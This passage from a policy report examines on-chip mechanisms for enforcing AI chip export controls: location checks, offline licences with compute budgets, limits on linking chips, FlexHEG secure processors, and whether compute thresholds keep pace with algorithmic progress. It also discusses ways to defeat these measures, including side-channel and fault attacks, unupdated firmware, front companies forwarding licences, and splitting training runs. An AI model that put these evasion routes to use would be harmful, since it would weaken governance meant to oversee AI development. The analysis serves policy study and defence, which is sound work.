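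The Act may not lead to delay checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or periodic visits to the buyer's site. The department would choose the mechanism and would have to require only one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists statements from the companies among the options. Such statements would add little, since a front company that lies about who owns it can also lie about where its chips are.

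Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The calculation for inspections also depends on surprise, because an owner with enough warning could borrow chips to replace missing ones, unless inspectors check each chip's identity.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Opponents also fear that the requirements would reduce exports. Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, replied in a letter to congressional leaders that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals. The companies, which develop location technology, acknowledged that they would benefit from the bill.

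### Nvidia's objections and its own software

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made the company's case against built-in controls in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hidden way into a chip, or a remote off switch, would give hackers a permanent weakness to attack and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished such features from optional software that the user controls.

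That argument is strongest against remote control. A location check needs only a signed reply and doesn't have to give the server any power over the chip. But it still adds code that might contain flaws.

There is now less doubt that the technology is feasible. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. But the company already offers Fleet Intelligence, software that uses data from servers and communication delays to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

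On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the US. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the Commerce Department uses its records in audits. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites. It had reportedly taken a smaller step earlier by making monitoring a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

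The new requirement could expose a neocloud that reports fewer chips than it bought, if someone compares the two numbers. But it doesn't cover every kind of buyer, and a smuggler can leave the software off. Nvidia also sells many chips through computer makers, so it may not know which final buyer should be reporting a given chip. A legal requirement that applied to every exported chip would close some of these gaps.

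### China's concerns about backdoors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors.

China's worry is reasonable even if no backdoor exists. A buyer can't easily inspect the code inside a chip, and a chip that regularly contacts foreign servers could send out more than its location. The chip's maker could also change the code in a later update, perhaps under orders from its government. Buyers in other countries have the same reasons for concern.

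Supporters of location checks can answer part of this. Scher and Thiergart note that a check may reveal only a chip's general location, which is less intrusive than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. The owner could also put a filter between the chip and the internet that lets out only replies of a fixed length. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, so hourly checks would send out about 1.5 kilobytes a day. That is far too little to copy a model's weights, though a malicious chip might still be able to hide a password or encryption key in its signatures.

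Publishing the design would let both governments look for hidden functions. According to Ansari, Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for a similar security processor. Buyers would still need evidence that the factory had built the published design. No filter or published code would satisfy a government that objects to the US knowing where its chips are.

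## Chips that stop working without a licence

Offline licensing is an on-chip mechanism, a function built into an AI chip or its firmware (the basic software stored on the chip) that reports on or restricts how the chip is used. A chip with offline licensing works only while it has a regulator's permission, and it stops when the permission runs out, even if nobody knows the chip is missing. By contrast, a smuggled chip that fails a location check keeps working until somebody acts on the result.

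### A licence with a budget

Petrie (2024) gives a detailed design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Each licence is a small file that contains the chip's identity number, the licence's own number and the amount of use it allows. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware holds the matching public key.

1. **Start-up.** The chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware and refuses to run any other.
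2. **Licence check.** The chip looks for a licence with a valid signature, its own identity number and a higher licence number than any it has used before.
3. **Recording.** The chip stores the licence number, so that the owner can't use the same licence twice, and adds the permitted amount to a meter.
4. **Counting.** The meter runs down while the chip is on.
5. **Stop.** At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it refuses to compute.

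The chip needs no network connection for any of this, because an owner can email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator and carry the licences into an isolated data centre. Some versions slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. He also notes that Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock later.

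A licence doesn't prove where the chip is. A front company in Singapore could apply for licences and forward them to a buyer in China. Petrie therefore suggests unannounced inspections. The regulator would then stop issuing licences for any chips that inspectors could not find. Location checks could serve the same purpose.

### The budget that would stop a large training run

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take

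10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 29 days. To prevent it, the regulator has to keep the total below 10^26, which means less than 10^21 operations per chip. If each licence allows 10^20 operations, it lasts 2.9 days, and the run needs ten licences for every chip. The regulator then has nine renewals at which to stop it.

Petrie's design counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work, because every AI chip can already count them. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. In that time, the 100,000 chips can perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Four licences per chip would keep the total just under 10^26, and the fifth would take it over. But the count doesn't show how much work a chip does in each cycle, so if better software doubled that work, the third licence would take the total over 10^26.

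The same budget would also stop much harmless work. A chip that runs all year at this speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, so a yearly limit of 10^21 would leave it idle for 11 months. A company that uses its chips to answer customers' questions would need many renewals. The meter can't show whether the chips are answering questions or training a forbidden model, so the regulator still has to judge each application, even though the shutdown itself requires no judgment.

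The limit per chip also depends on how many chips take part. With 200,000 chips, each could have only half the budget. Two companies with 100,000 chips each could divide a run so that neither reached 10^26 alone. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call this task splitting and argue that regulators would need to track computation across separate systems to catch it.

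Short licences give the regulator more control, but the chip may not have room to record them all. The safest place to record used licences is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and Petrie estimates that only tens or hundreds may be available. If each licence uses one fuse and the chip has 50 to last five years, each licence must cover about 37 days, so one licence per chip would permit the whole 29-day run. Alternatively, Petrie suggests, the chip could send the regulator a new random request each time it starts, which removes the need for a record but makes the system more complicated.

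### Limits on linking chips

Training a large model requires chips to work together, so a regulator could restrict the connections between them instead of counting operations. In a "fixed set" design, each chip can exchange data quickly with a small group of approved chips but only slowly with anything outside the group.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips. At the speed assumed above, one group would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations. To go faster, the developer would have to combine many groups and have them exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights that each group calculates during training.

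A full set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. One exchange would take 23 days over a link that carries 1 megabyte a second. The same link could carry all the text that the group produces for users, since even at 1,000 tokens a second per chip, that text comes to only about 0.6 megabytes a second. The group can therefore answer questions at full speed without needing to renew a licence.

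The choice of limit matters a great deal. According to Ansari, one proposal that grew out of a US government request for comment would allow up to 1 gigabyte a second of communication outside the group. At that rate, exchanging 2 terabytes would take about 33 minutes, which is far too slow for ordinary training, where chips exchange gradients after every step. But the computers that trained INTELLECT-1, which were in different places, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

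Methods for training models over slower connections are improving. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind that achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and they doubt that limits on linking chips will remain useful for long. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier models. A much tighter limit would remain useful for longer, but it would also interfere with scientific computing that needs many linked chips.

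### A protected processor beside the chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general design, called FlexHEG. A second processor, sealed in the same enclosure as the AI chip, examines the instructions and data that pass in or out of the chip. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can burn out fuses so that the chip never works again.

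The second processor could enforce licences or linking limits, and it could also track computation better than a simple meter. Each intermediate result would carry a signed receipt for the operations that produced it. If one chip uses 3 × 10^20 operations to produce a result and a second chip uses another 2 × 10^20 to build on it, the new receipt would show 5 × 10^20. A finished model's receipt would cover all the computation used to produce its weights, regardless of which chips or companies performed it.

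A regulator could then cap the training of any model at 10^26 operations without limiting how long chips can be used to answer questions. Splitting up the task would also no longer get around the cap, provided every chip in the run had such a processor.

The project's founding document, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The first requirement is close to what Anderson asked of a reference monitor in 1972. The second makes it harder to meet Anderson's other requirement, that people be able to verify the monitor, because a processor that can enforce almost any rule needs more complicated software than one that only counts, and people may not be able to verify all of it.

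Ansari points out that the design also concentrates enforcement in one component, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip. Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small locks across the chip instead, each able to disable a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100. An attacker would have to defeat many locks instead of one, but Ansari doubts that such small circuits have room for good protection against physical attacks.

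### How close these designs are to use

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware measures on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. "Requires R&D" means a measure is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Design | What exists | What is missing | Readiness or expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing through firmware | The H100 checks its firmware's signature and can block older versions | Licensing firmware; confirmed space to record used licences | Within a year, according to Petrie in 2024 |
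| Metering and licensing built into hardware | The H100 has counters for operations, data transfers and power | Counters and locks that the owner can't alter | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |
| Linking limits in cables and switches | Slower cables and ordinary inspections | An agreed limit and continuous monitoring | Near-term; under a year, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues |
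| Linking limits inside the chip | No chip with such a limit | A design and evidence about which limit would work | Speculative |
| FlexHEG | Open designs for secure processors | A tested processor and enclosure | Under two years for one version; several years for strong physical security |

By the estimate of Aarne and colleagues, which Ansari cites, chips with built-in hardware would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035 if chipmakers started in January 2027. The estimate for an early FlexHEG comes from Scher and Thiergart, who think engineers could attach one version to existing chips.

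In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a first version would take three months and a more robust one six. That may have been optimistic, because two years later Ansari still listed remote disablement under "requires R&D".

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect determined states to find ways around both built-in features and external devices until researchers solve several problems, including how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. They see more immediate promise in whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need little new technology but work only if someone reports a violation or an interviewer recognises a lie.

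### Tampering

Like the key used in location checks, a licence lock has to withstand attacks by the chip's owner. Ansari considers what attackers with different resources could do. A company trying to avoid a licence would mostly look for software flaws, and signed firmware can stop many of those attacks. A well-funded criminal group might also measure a chip's power use to learn its secrets, or disturb its voltage so that a check gives the wrong answer. A government laboratory could alter the circuits.

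At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 7,900 chips running for a year, so the laboratory would have to alter thousands of chips one by one without ruining them. Governments could do this more efficiently by tampering with the design or manufacture of the chips so that every one has a hidden weakness.

Experience with secure hardware is discouraging. Intel built a protected area called SGX into its processors to keep secrets safe even from the computer's owner. Researchers repeatedly found ways to extract those secrets, either by observing side effects of the processor's work or by causing faults. RAND researchers quoted by Ansari warn that the H100's security features don't protect the chip's operation against physical attack. Nvidia designed those features for cloud services, where customers share a machine they can't open.

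Supporters answer that the lock only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance, or ensure that tampering leaves damage an inspector can find. This is a reasonable argument about a company that wants to save money, but a weaker one about a government that would accept a high cost and could refuse inspections.

The manufacturer can repair a software flaw with an update, but an owner who wants to exploit the flaw won't install it. Petrie suggests having the chip sign a report of its firmware version, so that the regulator can see who has updated. The regulator could then refuse new licences to chips with old versions, but that would fail if the flaw let the chip run without a licence or send a false report. In that case, every chip with the old firmware could stay unlocked indefinitely.

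### Chips already sold

Rules for new chips affect existing ones only if their owners cooperate. Petrie's firmware could in principle be installed on chips already in data centres. Governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of buying more chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives work best on large companies that expect to keep buying. Someone with smuggled chips has no warranty to lose and a strong reason to avoid the update.

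Adding a FlexHEG device to existing chips would need even more cooperation, since technicians would have to install it and seal the enclosure. About 7,900 unmodified chips would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in a year, so even a programme that reached nearly every chip in the world could miss enough chips for such a run.

Old chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so this gap should shrink if the new chips come from manufacturers that take part. Ansari notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate advanced chipmaking and that China is investing heavily to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. If China succeeds, it could produce AI chips that need no licence. Strict controls may speed this up by giving Chinese buyers a stronger reason to choose domestic chips.

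### Who can sign, and who can refuse

Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can issue licences for every chip that trusts it. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators. Suppose each of three regulators has an independent 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year. The chance that a thief can forge a licence falls to about 0.03% if it needs any two signatures, and to one in a million if it needs all three.

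The manufacturer's key needs the same care, because it signs the firmware and a thief could use it to approve a version with no licence check. A dishonest employee could also defeat the check by hiding a flaw in an official release.

Requiring more signatures makes a licence harder to forge but easier to block. If all three regulators must sign, any one of them can shut down every chip by withholding its signature. If any two are enough, a hostile government can't do this alone, but neither can a government trying to stop a dangerous project that the other two support. Neither rule removes the political dispute, because governments still have to decide whether they fear improper use of the chips more than wrongful shutdowns.

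Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political. A few countries control the supply of advanced chips, and the power to refuse licences would give them lasting influence over everyone who buys the chips. Officials could also misuse that power against rivals, critics or small competitors of established AI companies. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, but Ansari says nobody has worked out the details of such an arrangement.

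Licensing doesn't require the remote access that Nvidia mainly objects to in "kill switches", because the regulator sends no command to the chip. But a hospital whose chips stopped would be affected in the same way. Petrie would let owners store several licences so that a delay at the regulator's office doesn't interrupt their work, though a larger reserve also makes a deliberate shutdown less effective. For example, an owner with 29 days of licences in reserve on 100,000 chips could finish a 10^26-operation run after the regulator had refused to issue any more.

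### Does a limit on computation limit danger?

Regulators limit computation because they can measure it before a model exists. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation.

Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Even a perfectly enforced hardware limit of 10^26 operations per model would have allowed all the models below that threshold.

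Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the required computation falls. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

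exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The table applies this factor to the examples above, with no improvement in the chips.

| | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for the same capability | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Time on 100,000 chips | 29 days | 4.8 days | 19 hours |
| Chips needed to finish in a year | 7,900 | 1,300 | 220 |
| Time on one group of 128 chips | 62 years | 10 years | 1.7 years |

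After one year, a single week-long licence for each of the 100,000 chips would permit the whole run. After two years, a group of 128 linked chips could complete it without exchanging gradients with any other group. Tampering also becomes more practical, because the attacker has to unlock only 220 chips instead of 7,900.

The factor of six is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. At 50, the run would need 4 × 10^22 operations after two years, and one group of 128 chips could finish it in nine days.

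The figures for small groups may be too pessimistic. Many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). On the other hand, progress may have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's published measure of how well its models predict text before later training has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. More computation could account for part of that.

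Anthropic's disclosure prompted a debate about whether agreements to limit computation can still work. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most such proposals, because computers too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest. Nesov guessed that training Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that matching it with newer methods would still take about 10^26.

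If Nesov is right, a limit somewhat below 10^26 would still block a copy of Fable 5, but not for long at a sixfold yearly improvement. A fixed limit can only delay the spread of a capability. Sytsma (2026) similarly argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that as a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce, more people have a reason to acquire it, including some whom governments want to exclude.

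Regulators could lower the limit as methods improve. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June, having earlier supported 10^26 as a starting point. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

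Ansari cites other researchers who want the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The two recommendations suit different aims. A rising threshold keeps regulators focused on the largest models of the day, whose training uses more computation each year, but the threshold has to fall to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit on computation whenever tests show that a model has reached a given level with less computation than before. Licensing makes this easy in one respect, because the regulator can grant smaller computation budgets without changing any hardware. But each reduction makes more universities and ordinary businesses subject to the limit, so the regulator has more applications to judge. According to Ansari, Puri found that a limit low enough to stop attacks with small AI systems would disrupt many legitimate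 uses.

A developer can also make a model more dangerous after its main training. Further training for a specific purpose typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, and a model can often solve harder problems if it spends more computation on each answer. A licence meter counts this work but can't identify it. FlexHEG receipts could count further training toward a model's total, but weights downloaded from the internet would have no receipt. Refusing to run such weights would follow the principle of fail-safe defaults but would also block the open models that many researchers use.

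*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computation that goes into making AI more capable, instead of the size of any one training run. Such a cap would also cover the many smaller experiments through which developers find more efficient methods. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. An independent auditor would verify each company's figures and would have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research and which as safety research.
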